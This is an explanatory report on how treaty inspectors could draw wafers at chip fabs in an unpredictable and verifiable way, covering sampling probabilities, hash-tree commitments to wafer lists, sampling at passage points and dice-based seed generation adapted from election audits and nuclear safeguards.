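# Unpredictable and verifiably random selection of wafers for treaty inspection

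## What is being drawn and what a fair draw must achieve

Random selection of wafers is a proposed way to check what a chip factory, or fab, makes. Inspectors would take a few hundred silicon wafers from the many thousands on site and compare the circuits on them with what the owner declared. The proposal is part of a wider debate about international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised processors, and only a handful of fabs can make the most advanced ones. A treaty could therefore limit AI by limiting chips, and each state would want evidence that its rivals were not secretly making extra chips. No such treaty is in force, and no treaty inspector has yet sampled wafers.

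The operator, the company or state that runs the fab, may have something to hide. The inspectorate, the treaty body that sends the inspectors, may be biased for or against particular operators. A sample of 300 wafers is good evidence about the remaining wafers only if neither party chose it.

### Wafers, lots and carriers

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs, on which a fab builds many copies of a chip. One wafer has room for roughly sixty processors the size of a typical AI accelerator. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the first step, lithography, as printing circuit patterns onto wafers with light. The fab repeats that step dozens of times, with etching, coating and cleaning in between, so an advanced wafer goes through a thousand or more operations before being cut into chips.

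A lot is a batch of up to 25 wafers that go through the process together, and a carrier is the sealed box that holds it. Small vehicles on ceiling rails lift a carrier from one machine and lower it onto the next. Carriers spend much of their time waiting, and the vehicles can park them in storage until a machine is free.

Automated wafer tracks can run between buildings. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that are connected by a bridge, with an automated track carrying wafers across it. The two buildings form one continuous cleanroom for production, but US export rules treat them as separate. An inspector allowed into only one of two such buildings could not select wafers that were in the other.

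Factory software, called a "manufacturing execution system", records each lot's product, sequence of steps, last completed step and current location. Individual wafers also carry an identity code, written by laser near the edge. Inspectors could get a wafer list from this software, a record of every wafer on site at a stated moment, and draw from that. But the operator runs the software, so inspectors can trust the list only as much as they trust the operator.

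Industry estimates of the time a leading-edge wafer spends in the fab commonly run from about 12 weeks to about 20, though chipmakers seldom publish the figure for a current process. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*, reported that one plant run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached 20,000 wafers a month on its newest process. A plant that held that rate steadily would have roughly 55,000 to 92,000 unfinished wafers inside it to draw from at any time.

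The long stay helps the inspectors. If every wafer spends at least twelve weeks on site and visits are never more than twelve weeks apart, every wafer will be there for at least one visit. But that visit may come in the wafer's first weeks, when it has few layers and may not yet show what it will become, and a finished wafer can leave within days unless the treaty imposes a holding time, a minimum period on site.

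### The violation at issue

Under a chip treaty, the operator would declare how many wafers of each product it makes. A violating wafer is one whose contents differ from the declaration or that the operator never declared. Mislabelling is plausible because the same class of process can make very different chips. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC's 7-nanometre-class products include both a mobile phone processor and Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator. An operator that makes both could record accelerator lots as phone chips.

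The cruder way to cheat is to leave wafers out of the records. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how nuclear inspection methods might apply to AI chips. The first form of cheating he considered was a fab declaring its machines truthfully but under-reporting their output. He suggested measuring output with instruments on the machines, tracking purchases of manufacturing materials, and permanently monitoring everything that leaves the site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, added that a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines limits how much it could make.

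These checks work well for quantity, but a fab that produces exactly as many wafers as it declares and misdescribes one in a hundred of them could pass every check. Inspectors therefore have to examine the wafers themselves, though they cannot examine all of them.

A hundred diverted wafers, at sixty processors each, would yield about 6,000 processors, minus any lost to defects. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of treaty proposals from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the size above which satellites reliably spot a data centre at 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Even this fairly small diversion could therefore fill a site that satellites might miss. They also point out that if every new chip is monitored from the time it is made, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. This is much of the reason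 to catch violations at the fab.

Drawing wafers at a declared fab does nothing about a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is tolerable for now, because a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this to become less true as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

### What chance buys

Suppose a fab, or one part of a large fab, has 10,000 wafers, and the operator has put forbidden chips on 100 of them. Inspectors draw 300 wafers at random, with every wafer equally likely to be chosen.

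Each violating wafer then has a 3% chance of being sampled. The operator avoids detection only if the sample misses all 100, which has a probability of about 0.97^100, or just under 5%. (The exact figure is 4.7%, because inspectors cannot draw the same wafer twice.) So inspectors who examine 3% of the wafers have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one violating wafer, and on average they would draw three.

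The 95% figure depends on the size of the violation. With 200 violating wafers, the chance of catching at least one is above 99%; with 50 it is about 78%, and with 10 only about 26%. The last figure is a concern for a very strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and a single good wafer yields more than that. Random draws of this size catch bulk diversion but will usually miss a handful of violating wafers on any one visit.

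Cheating slowly does not improve the operator's odds, though. If the operator makes 10 violating wafers for each of ten inspections, with new wafers and a new draw every time, its chance of escaping all ten is again about 5%. It does gain time, since the inspectors may not catch anything until late in the series.

Fab size has little effect on the chance of detection if the number of violating wafers grows in proportion. In a fab with 80,000 wafers, 1% of them violating, a random draw of 300 still has about a 95% chance of including at least one violating wafer. If the number of violating wafers stays at 100, that chance falls to about 31%, and the inspectors would need to draw some 2,400 wafers to get back to 95%.

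All of this assumes that the laboratory recognises every violating wafer it receives. If it recognised only half of them, the 95% in the main example would fall to about 78%.

It also assumes that inspectors draw wafers one at a time. Wafers in a lot stay together, so the 100 violating wafers probably sit in four of the 400 carriers. If inspectors took twelve full carriers, they would still get 300 wafers, but their chance of including one of those four carriers would be only about 12%, compared with the 95% chance of finding a violating wafer when drawing individually. Individual draws take far more work, because the 300 wafers will be spread across more than half of the fab's carriers, and somebody has to fetch and open each one.

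### What a second try costs

Suppose now that someone can see the result of the draw, dislike it, and have it done again. Call the chance that one honest draw misses every violating wafer *b*. A single draw catches the violation with probability 1 − *b*. If the cheat can make *k* independent draws and keep whichever he likes, he fails only when all *k* of them would have caught him, which happens with probability (1 − *b*) multiplied by itself *k* times. His chance of success is therefore

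1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*

With *b* at 5%, the inspectors' position gets worse quickly.

| Draws the cheat can choose from | Chance that the violation escapes | Chance that inspectors catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 10 | about 40% | about 60% |
| 100 | over 99% | under 1% |

On average it takes twenty draws to find one that misses, and a computer can run twenty draws before anyone could notice. A bigger sample only means that a cheat needs more tries. With 600 wafers instead of 300, an honest draw would miss about one time in 500. The inspectors would then have an 81% chance of catching a cheat who had a hundred tries, but practically no chance against one who had ten thousand.

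Someone can get an extra draw without openly asking for one, and most of the ways to do so can be explained innocently. An operator might report a power failure just after learning which wafers the inspectors want, forcing the visit to start over. A state that contributes to the random number might withhold its contribution once it has worked out the result. An official at the inspectorate might rerun the selection program until it spares an ally.

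Retries also help someone who wants a particular wafer selected. The inspectorate's staff come from states with chip industries, and one of them might want a close look at a competitor's newest design. Any given wafer has a 3% chance of selection in an honest draw, but with 23 tries the chance of getting it into the sample rises to about 50%.

Knowing the draw in advance is worse than retrying it. An operator that knows which 300 wafers will be drawn needs to replace only the three or so of its 100 violating wafers that are among them. The probability of detection then drops to zero, however large the sample.

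### Six requirements

From this arithmetic, and from what states are likely to put up with, come six requirements for a fair draw.

1. The operator cannot predict it. The operator learns which wafers the inspectors want only when it is too late to move, swap or relabel them.
2. Nobody can steer it. This applies to the inspectorate and to every treaty party as much as to the operator, and it rules out quiet retries as well as outright choice.
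3. It covers every wafer. Wafers in machines, on the ceiling rails, in storage, on a bridge to the next building or set aside for rework all have the same chance of selection. If the operator can keep a wafer out of the draw, the chance of catching that wafer is nil, and the 95% does not apply to it.
4. All parties can check it. A state that trusts neither the operator nor the inspectorate can repeat the calculation afterwards and arrive at the same wafers.
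5. It protects trade secrets. A full wafer list would show a competitor which customers the fab serves, in what volumes and at what stage.
6. Nobody can block it. An operator that can halt the draw after seeing the result has a retry, and one that can declare any wafer out of reach has a veto over the evidence.

The fifth is there for political reasons, and the arithmetic would work without it. Baker found that negotiators of nuclear treaties were under pressure to protect state and commercial secrets and limit disruption while trying to make inspection effective. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their own draft risks leaking sensitive information. States would probably not sign a treaty whose draw exposed a fab's order book.

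The first and fourth requirements conflict. Until the inspectors have the wafers in hand, the random number behind the selection must be secret or not yet exist, because the operator could use it to work out which wafers will be chosen. Afterwards, it must be public, along with enough about the wafer list to show that the number picks out those wafers. Otherwise the inspectorate could have made up the number after choosing the wafers it wanted. The solution is to fix and reveal each piece of information in a strict order. A cryptographic commitment, a short published code that fixes a secret list or number without revealing it, helps with this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses a "transparency-security tradeoff" among the general difficulties of verifying AI agreements. The wafer draw is a small and unusually tractable case of it, since most of the conflict is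 about timing.

### What existing proposals specify

Several treaty proposals already include fab inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and marked three as including inspections of chip fabs and six as including some form of production tracking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspection as a way to confirm that a fab stays within a limit on the number of chips or makes only authorised designs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require new AI chips to be tracked as fabs produce them, and would stop production at any fab where tracking was impossible.

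The literature on sampling is thinner. In 2023 Baker recommended inspections at short notice and at random times, with heavy use of random sampling. He described inspectors naming a random set of chip identifiers that the site must then produce, but gave no sample sizes. He argued that random sampling finds violations quickly when they make up a sizeable share of the total, and cited the central limit theorem, though multiplying the escape probabilities, as above, is enough to show this. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues suggested that inspectors could look at "a sample of chips, potentially midway through production", which in practice means wafers, but did not say who would choose the sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, wanted inspectors to confirm that a small number of randomly selected finished chips match the approved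 design. They rated physical inspection of fabs, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year, and left the details of production tracking to future work.

More recent papers have not filled the gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes taking finished chips apart to see whether their performance is creeping upward, but does not explain how inspectors would obtain them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on verifying what chips do once they are in data centres, which is reasonable if one expects verification at the fab to be easy. It may be easy, but an inspector who asks for "a random sample" and accepts whatever the operator provides learns very little, and none of these proposals sets out a procedure that would prevent this.

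Nobody seems to have published a step-by-step method for drawing wafers under an AI treaty. Inspectors in nuclear safeguards and arms control, and election auditors, have had to solve the same problem with real adversaries, and cryptographers have studied how parties who distrust each other can agree on a random number. Their methods were not designed for fabs, where wafers move automatically and the list of them changes by the minute.

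## Fixing the wafer list before the draw

The simplest way to draw wafers is by their numbers on the operator's wafer list. The operator could tamper with that list, so it has to commit to the list before the seed exists. The seed is the random number that determines the whole selection.

### Writing the list

For a fab, the practice of nuclear accountants, arms-control researchers and election auditors suggests the following procedure.

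1. The inspectorate names a cut-off time, say 06:00. The list must cover every wafer on site at that moment.
2. The operator exports one entry per wafer. Each entry holds the wafer's identifier, its lot, its carrier, its slot in the carrier (1 to 25), its location, its declared product and the last process step it completed.
3. The operator sorts the entries by wafer identifier, under a rule that the treaty laid down in advance, and numbers them.
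4. The operator computes one hash from the sorted list and publishes it together with the number of entries. Only then does anyone begin to produce the seed.

The contents of an entry follow nuclear practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects holders of nuclear material to record its location and unique identity. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011) adds the material's type, form and quantity.

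Listing each wafer separately takes more work than listing each lot, but a lot entry doesn't show which wafers are in the lot. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Department of Energy auditors found lots of 3 to 157 nuclear items recorded in a way that violated the laboratory's own plan. They also warned that some lots might have gone many years without a physical check.

Nuclear plants have more time to settle their inventories. US federal regulations (eCFR) require certain plants to count all their material at least every nine months and give them 60 days to reconcile their records with the count. A fab's list would be out of date within a minute, because the vehicles keep moving carriers. The list therefore records where wafers were at one moment, and the operator must also log every later move so that inspectors can trace a drawn wafer from its 06:00 position to its current one.

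The cut-off also needs a rule for wafers in transit. A carrier crossing the bridge between two buildings at 06:00 could end up on both buildings' lists or on neither. The simplest remedy is a single list for the whole site, with each vehicle listed as a location.

### One code for the whole list

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. Pomper, Alberque and colleagues (2022), in *Everything Counts*, a study of how to limit short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, name the two properties that matter. Nobody can work back from the code to the data, and no two sets of data give the same code. (Strictly, such pairs exist, but nobody can find one if the function is sound.)

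The operator could fix the list by hashing all of it at once, but inspectors would then need to see all 10,000 entries to check one wafer. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Pomper and colleagues illustrate it with four pieces of data, which here can be four wafers.

The operator hashes each entry separately, which gives Hash-1 to Hash-4. It joins Hash-1 to Hash-2 and hashes the pair to get Hash-12, and gets Hash-34 in the same way. Then it hashes Hash-12 together with Hash-34 to get the top hash, and publishes only that.

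Suppose the seed later picks wafer 1. The operator hands over the entry for wafer 1, along with Hash-2 and Hash-34. The inspectors hash the entry, join the result to Hash-2 and hash again, then join that to Hash-34 and hash once more. If the final result matches the published code, the entry was on the list when the operator committed to it. Whether each code is joined on the left or the right also shows that this was entry number 1.

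Doubling the list adds only one accompanying code per opened entry. A list of 10,000 wafers needs 14 codes per opened entry, and a list of 92,000, the upper estimate for a large fab, needs 17. At 32 bytes each, the codes for one entry take up about half a kilobyte.

The tree can leak information about other wafers, however. To prove the entry for wafer 1, the operator had to hand over Hash-2, the hash of somebody else's wafer. A competitor who got hold of Hash-2 could hash guesses at the entry until one matched. If an entry consisted of a six-digit lot number, a slot number, one of 40 products and one of 1,000 process steps, there would be a trillion possibilities, and one modern graphics processor could try them all within minutes. Adding the location would lengthen the search to perhaps a day.

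*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), proposes a hash tree that would let North Korea commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without handing over a target list. They point out that a hash conceals its contents only if the contents are sufficiently random. The standard remedy is a salt, a separate long random number that the operator adds to each entry before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess the salt as well as the entry, which is infeasible. The operator reveals each salt only when it opens that entry.

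### Why the seed has to come second

Suppose the operator learns the seed while it can still edit the wafer list. If the seed selects position 4,182, the operator can put a compliant wafer there and do the same at every other selected position, so evading detection doesn't depend on chance.

Sorting the list by identifier stops the operator from reordering it directly, but the operator also assigns the identifiers. It could rename lots in its software and re-mark a few wafers to shift every later entry up or down the list. Even if it couldn't predict the effect of a renaming, each one would give it another try at the draw.

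Election auditors have the same worry. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) describe checking election results by examining a random sample of paper ballots. They warn that an adversary who knows the seed before the order of the ballots is fixed might arrange for the sample to support a false result. They suggest it may be safer for each polling place to generate its own seed after staff have stacked the ballots.

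An early hash does not prevent all manipulation. An operator might publish hashes for several versions of the list and later claim that all but the convenient one were tests, so the treaty should recognise only the first hash that reaches the inspectorate after the cut-off. The operator could also change the salts, which alters the top hash without moving any wafer. If the seed were computed from the top hash, the operator could try new salts until the draw suited it, so the seed has to come from another source.

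Philippe and colleagues add a random number from the inspecting side to each commitment, to prove that the other side produced the commitment after receiving the number. In a fab, the inspectorate could send such a number, unrelated to the seed, at the cut-off. The operator would then have to compute the hash between the cut-off and the draw. That wouldn't show that the data are current, because the operator could still hash yesterday's list.

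The operator might also pad the list. Listing each of the 9,900 innocent wafers in the running example twice would lengthen the list to 19,900 entries and reduce the chance of catching at least one of the 100 violating wafers with 300 draws from 95% to about 78%. Because the list must be sorted, the two entries for a wafer would be side by side, and inspectors could expose the duplicates almost at once by asking for the identifiers on either side of each drawn entry. If the operator scattered the duplicates instead, the opened identifiers would not be in ascending order. Padding with wafers that do not exist is riskier, since the operator would have to produce any that were drawn.

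### The warhead model

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes the closest worked-out model, a system in which the United States and Russia would each keep a sealed "passport" for every warhead. Whenever a warhead moves, is repaired or changes status, its owner adds a row with the time, place, status, components, operation and staff responsible. The owner salts and hashes each field separately, builds a small hash tree from them and sends the top hash to the other state. Each row also includes the top hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old row without breaking the chain.

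At agreed intervals, the other state chooses some of the hashes it has received and asks to see particular fields. In Perry's example, Russia asks where a certain event took place and what it was. The United States opens only those two fields, which show maintenance in Texas, and the link to the preceding row. Russia can then infer that the preceding row also concerned a warhead in Texas, because maintenance does not move the warhead.

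A separate salt for each field would suit a fab, because the operator could open a wafer's identifier to every treaty party, to show that the right wafer was drawn, and reveal the product only to the inspectors. The operator also doesn't have to store millions of salts, since Perry generates them all from one secret key.

The system also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the recipient that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For each new row, the owner proves that the row follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules, for instance that time has moved forward and that a journey took a permitted number of hours. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the permitted time, the owner cannot produce the proof and has to flag an exception and explain it. The other state then accepts the explanation or takes the matter to a joint commission.

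The sealed rows hide where each warhead is, which rows belong to which warhead, and how many warheads there are. They prove that the owner fixed its records at the time and that the records follow the rules. A wafer draw would have to be slightly less secret, because a seed can pick fairly from a list only if everyone knows how long the list is.

The United States and Russia do not trust each other's hash functions, so Perry's system runs an American and a Russian function side by side and joins the results. A cheater would have to break both. A treaty that included China would presumably add a Chinese function, but Perry leaves China's standards to future work.

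Perry built and timed a working prototype. On a server with 64 gigabytes of memory, preparation took more than four minutes, and generating a zero-knowledge proof then took about 33 minutes. The recipient could check the proof in under 0.025 seconds. Making a plain commitment took about 0.16 seconds.

These figures suggest that a fab could adopt the commitments without the proofs, since the draw needs only the commitments. A plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month, in lots of 25 that each go through a thousand operations, records some 27,000 lot operations a day. One server could commit to a day's operations in little more than an hour. Proving that each operation followed the rules would keep nearly 700 such servers busy around the clock, though Perry expects a hash function designed for these proofs to cut the work greatly.

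Fixing the wafer list does not make its records true. Perry argues that both states keep accurate warhead databases for their own sake, since a wrong location could mean a lost weapon. A fab has the same incentive to record locations accurately, because a vehicle that follows a false record will arrive at an empty shelf. The incentive does not extend to product names, because the machines work from recipes, and the operator can export a list that calls an accelerator lot a phone chip without disturbing production. A commitment only stops the operator from changing the list afterwards, and it takes laboratory analysis of the drawn wafer to show that the product name was false.

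### Wafers that are not on the list

If the operator leaves its 100 violating wafers off the list, inspectors cannot draw any of them, even if they draw all 10,000 entries.

The warhead tracking system has the same limit. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reports that William Moon, who led the technical team, acknowledged at a December 2022 presentation that the system would track only declared warheads. He thought that a state would find it difficult to run a separate inventory system for undeclared ones, but left the problem to a fuller verification scheme.

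Financial auditors deal with this by checking in both directions. McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International*, teaching material for auditors, calls the two checks "sheet to floor" and "floor to sheet". In a fab, inspectors doing a record-to-wafer check start from an entry on the list, find the wafer, and confirm that it matches the entry. In a wafer-to-record check, they start from a wafer they come across, and the operator has to open its entry. If it has no entry, the wafer is undeclared.

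The usual check goes from record to wafer. According to the NRC, the main purpose of a physical inventory is to confirm that nuclear materials are where the records place them. The record-to-wafer check catches mislabelled wafers and invented entries, but only the wafer-to-record check can catch a wafer left out of the records.

Neither gives a clear answer when the records are sloppy. World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting* reports an audit of 48 guns belonging to the nuclear regulator. Its records placed 17 of them at headquarters, where auditors found only two, and 13 serial numbers were wrong. The auditors eventually accounted for every gun. An automated fab should keep much better records, but an operator caught with an unlisted wafer will call it a clerical error, so the treaty needs to set in advance how many such errors are allowed.

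### Drawing places and times

Wafer-to-record checks also need random selection, because inspectors who wander around will see what the operator leaves in their way. Inspectors cannot draw unlisted wafers by number, but they can randomly select places where wafers could be. A fab has a limited number of these: storage slots, the loading ports where vehicles set carriers down on a machine, the vehicles, and the insides of machines, which hold wafers outside their carriers.

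A hypothetical fab area has 560 storage slots, 160 loading ports and 80 vehicles, for a total of 800 places that can hold a carrier. Declared carriers occupy 400 of these places at any moment. The operator has also hidden 100 undeclared wafers in four extra carriers. Inspectors draw places at random, open any carrier they find there and read the marks on every wafer inside.

If inspectors check 60 places at one moment, they have a 27% chance of finding at least one of the four carriers. With 200 places the chance is 68%, and reaching 95% takes about 420, more than half of all the places. Drawing whole carriers has the same weakness, but checking more places takes less work here because the inspectors only read marks and send nothing to a laboratory.

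Repeated small checks work as well as one large check. Checking 60 places at each of ten random moments gives about a 96% chance of detection overall, provided that the four carriers stay on site throughout. Drawing the time at random matters as much as drawing the place, because an operator who knew that inspectors would look at loading port 31 at 02:40 would keep it clear until they had looked. Since a vehicle can move a carrier while an inspector is walking towards it, the inspectors also need either cameras at the drawn places or a halt to all movement.

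An empty place can also show that the committed list is wrong, if the list has a carrier there at that moment.

The scheme now depends on the map of places, which the operator could falsify by leaving out a storeroom. Philippe and colleagues avoid a declared map by laying a grid of 151,200 points over the whole of North Korea, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. Each point has its own entry in the hash tree, and an empty point's entry is a commitment to "nothing". If the United States suspects a place, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that entry. The opened entry will show either that the site was on the list all along or that North Korea committed to there being nothing there, which a special inspection can check.

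Inspectors could divide a fab in the same way, including the space under the floor and above the ceiling, but random sampling is a poor way to check such a grid. A cleanroom of 200 by 100 metres has 20,000 squares of one metre, and if a hidden cupboard fills just one of them, checking 300 random squares has a 1.5% chance of finding it. Inspectors would do better to survey the entire building. This is practical because shelves and machines change over months, while wafers move every minute, so one thorough survey would stay largely accurate if inspectors also checked later alterations. The fab inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe include cameras and interviews with employees, and a technician may well know about a storeroom that a survey misses.

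### Sampling wafers as they pass

Inspectors can also do without lists and maps if every wafer has to pass a certain point. They select each wafer with the same fixed probability as it arrives, independently of the others.

Ottoboni and colleagues developed this method, which statisticians call Bernoulli sampling, for ballots. Most election audits need a manifest, a list of how many ballots there are and where officials keep them. With Bernoulli sampling, a poll worker in effect tosses a biased coin for each ballot and examines it if the coin comes up heads. The method does not depend on how many ballots there are or on what happens at other polling places. Ottoboni and colleagues calculated from 2016 US presidential election results that examining 1% of ballots, about ten per precinct, would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the result in 42 states if the reported margins were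 right.

Tossing a coin for every item is tedious, so they use a shortcut called geometric skipping. Instead of deciding about each item, the auditor draws the number of items to move forward to the next selected one. If *p* is the selection probability and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, that number is

ln(*U*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

With *p* at 3%, a *U* of 0.5 gives a step of 23, so the auditor takes the 23rd item. If the next *U* is 0.9, the step is 4, and the auditor takes the 27th item. The average step is about 33 items.

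In a fab, the passage point could be the door through which finished wafers leave. At a selection rate of 3%, inspectors would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of a hundred violating wafers, the same as in a draw of 300 from 10,000. The operator cannot lower this chance by sending more compliant wafers through.

The drawback is that nobody knows the sample size in advance. If 10,000 wafers pass, inspectors will take 300 on average, and about 95% of the time they will take between 265 and 335. The laboratory has to accept however many are selected. If inspectors stopped once they had 300, any wafers arriving after that would escape selection, and the operator would send the violating ones last.

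Geometric skipping also has a drawback for wafers that it does not have for a stack of ballots, because the ballots are already in a fixed order, while the operator decides which wafer arrives next. If the operator could read the inspectors' device and see that the next step was 99, it could send 98 violating wafers through without any being selected. At a passage point it is safer to make a separate random draw for each wafer after it arrives, which an electronic device can do easily.

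Ottoboni and colleagues note that their method requires knowing where all the ballots are. In a fab, the equivalent requirement is that every wafer must go through the passage point. A door is a poor choice if the building has several, because wafers can leave by another. Lithography is better, because a wafer that skips it never becomes a chip. Ottoboni and colleagues also show how the chances from repeated rounds combine. A wafer that visits the lithography machines 30 times, with a 0.1% chance of selection each time, has about a 3% chance overall. Inspectors would need a device at every lithography machine, which is a much heavier presence than occasional visits.

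### Wafer marks and chip identifiers

All these checks assume that inspectors can tell which wafer they are holding. Ottoboni and colleagues admit that there is no obvious way to verify afterwards that auditors examined the right ballots, and that only observers on the spot can do so. Unique numbers on the ballots would help but might compromise voters' anonymity, which is not a concern with wafers.

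The laser-written code is the only identifier on an unfinished wafer. It works for logistics but is weak proof of identity, because the operator owns the marking machine. The operator can write the same code on two wafers, one compliant and one violating, and show inspectors the compliant one. Checking records against wafers will never expose this. Inspectors who read marks at many places simultaneously might find the duplicate code, but only if they come across both wafers.

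Inspectors could add their own marks. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors tag items at North Korean sites with unique identifiers as they verify them. A tag on a wafer would have to survive a thousand or more operations without contaminating the machines. Tagging the carriers is easy, but it doesn't identify the wafers inside.

Finished chips have a stronger identifier, the electronic chip ID. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya about chip smuggling, describes it as a number that the manufacturer burns into tiny fuses on each chip while the chip is still part of the wafer. The number typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. Anyone with access to the circuit board can read the ID through the chip's test pins. A forger can garble it by blowing more fuses, but cannot restore a blown fuse without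 opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with specialised equipment.

The post urges TSMC to put the identifiers of all the chips it has made into a hash tree and publish only the top hash. This would cost almost nothing and make later tampering with the records detectable. The author infers that TSMC has these records but provides no documentation of them.

The original record might be false, since the fuses protect an identifier only after someone writes it. The author calls this scenario "somewhat contrived", which is fair for chips that TSMC made before anyone had a reason to hide them. Under a treaty it becomes the main threat, because the operator under suspicion programs the fuses. It could burn the identifier of a declared phone chip into an accelerator, or the same identifier into two accelerators.

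Even so, inspectors can use chip identifiers to check a wafer against its record long after it has left the fab. If they read an accelerator's identifier at a data centre, they can ask the fab's operator to open the matching entry in its committed list. An identifier with no entry points to an undeclared wafer, an entry that reads "phone chip" points to a mislabelled wafer, and an identifier found in two data centres points to a copy.

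## Producing the random number: dice, sealed seeds and joint commitments

Once the operator has committed to its wafer list, the parties need a seed that none of them could foresee or choose. They can generate it themselves in a meeting room at the fab, without any outside service. The best-documented practice comes from US election officials, who generate seeds in much the same way to select ballots for audit. Their main worry is a dishonest colleague, not a state that owns the building, so a treaty would have to strengthen any procedures it borrowed from them.

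### Dice, coins and numbered balls

Dice are the usual choice because everyone present can watch them fall. A ten-sided die gives one decimal digit per roll, and it takes 67 coin tosses to match 20 rolls. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026 to begin audits in 20 counties. In Pennsylvania that month, ten employees took turns rolling until they had a 20-digit number, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

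In *Election Audits*, Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill (2006) complained that none of the US states requiring audits specified how to make the random selection, and that counties undermined public oversight by using software for it. They proposed dice or lotteries instead, but acknowledged that each has pitfalls, some of them hard to spot, and that some officials were wary of dice because of the link with gambling.

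In the simplest version, officials roll one die for each digit of the number they need. For a list of 10,000 wafers, they would roll four dice of different colours, and a 7, 3, 2 and 3 would pick wafer 7,323. They would do this 300 times.

Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, objected that people can watch a process without being able to verify it. A skilled official can switch a crooked die in and out in plain sight, or put a little glue on one face. Testing the dice beforehand does not solve this, since nobody can prove that the tested dice are the ones on the table. Their example is a die that never lands below five. A cheat can hide violating wafers in positions whose digits are all below five, without knowing which digit that die will supply. A list of 10,000 wafers has 625 such positions, more than enough for the 100 violating wafers in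 the running example, and no sample would include them.

Numbered balls and paper lots also have weaknesses. Lots should be uniform in size, shape and colour, as Hall advised counties that preferred them to dice in *Doing Post-Election Audits of Paper Records in California Right*. COPs, a citizens' oversight wiki, objected to a procedure in which officials drew balls by hand from clear plastic containers, because the person drawing might try to pick particular balls. Poor mixing can bias a draw even when officials are honest. For the 1970 US draft lottery, officials loaded capsules for the 366 possible birthdays month by month and did not mix them enough, so men born late in the year tended to get early call-up numbers.

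A faulty procedure can bias a selection even when the balls are fair. Alameda County in California used ten balls in a rotating hopper to choose among 1,204 precincts. Officials drew the last three digits first. If these came to between 205 and 999, they stopped, because only one precinct had that ending. Otherwise they drew a 0 or a 1 for the thousands digit. Hall (2008), in *On Improving the Uniformity of Randomness with Alameda County’s Random Selection Process*, showed that this extra draw gave 409 precincts, 34% of the total, half the chance of the others. Discarding any invalid number and redrawing all the digits fixes this. Redrawing only the offending digit would be much worse. In Hall's example, that shortcut makes five precincts about 67 times as likely to be picked as most others.

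Hall did not find the county's error very troubling, because the audit still deterred fraud. A similar error would matter more in a fab inspection, since the operator would know the procedure and could put violating wafers where they were less likely to be drawn. If the 100 violating wafers all sat in half-chance positions, a draw of 300 would catch at least one of them about 84% of the time instead of 95%. A member of the public spotted the Alameda flaw just by following the steps, though the same mistake inside a program might have gone unnoticed for years.

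Physical draws are also slow. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that at five seconds a roll, selecting just under 400 items takes more than half an hour, and they expect bored officials to make mistakes and observers to stop paying attention. Dice are far too slow for methods that need a separate random number for every item. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, calculated that six rolls for each of 5,000 precincts would take over 83 hours. Doing the same for 10,000 wafers would take about a week of continuous rolling.

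### Stretching a short roll

Rivest proposed rolling 15 dice once, in public, to produce a seed, then using a formula to calculate a number for each precinct. The formula joins pieces of the seed to pieces of the precinct's number, adds three square roots and keeps only the digits after the decimal point. In a 5% audit, officials check every precinct whose result is 0.05 or less. Anyone can confirm the outcome on a pocket calculator, and Rivest bought a suitable one for $3.15.

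He called the formula a heuristic, and his statistical tests found no weakness in it. Against a state with its own codebreakers, a standard cryptographic generator would be the safer choice. A simple generator of this kind attaches the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the seed and hashes each combination. The same seed always produces the same sequence, but changing one digit of the seed produces a completely different one.

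The two camps disagreed about trust in computers. Several papers had discouraged any computer-based selection, and one had proposed a legal ban. Calandrino and colleagues replied that nobody has to trust the computer, because the seed and the formula are public and every party can run the calculation on its own machine and compare results.

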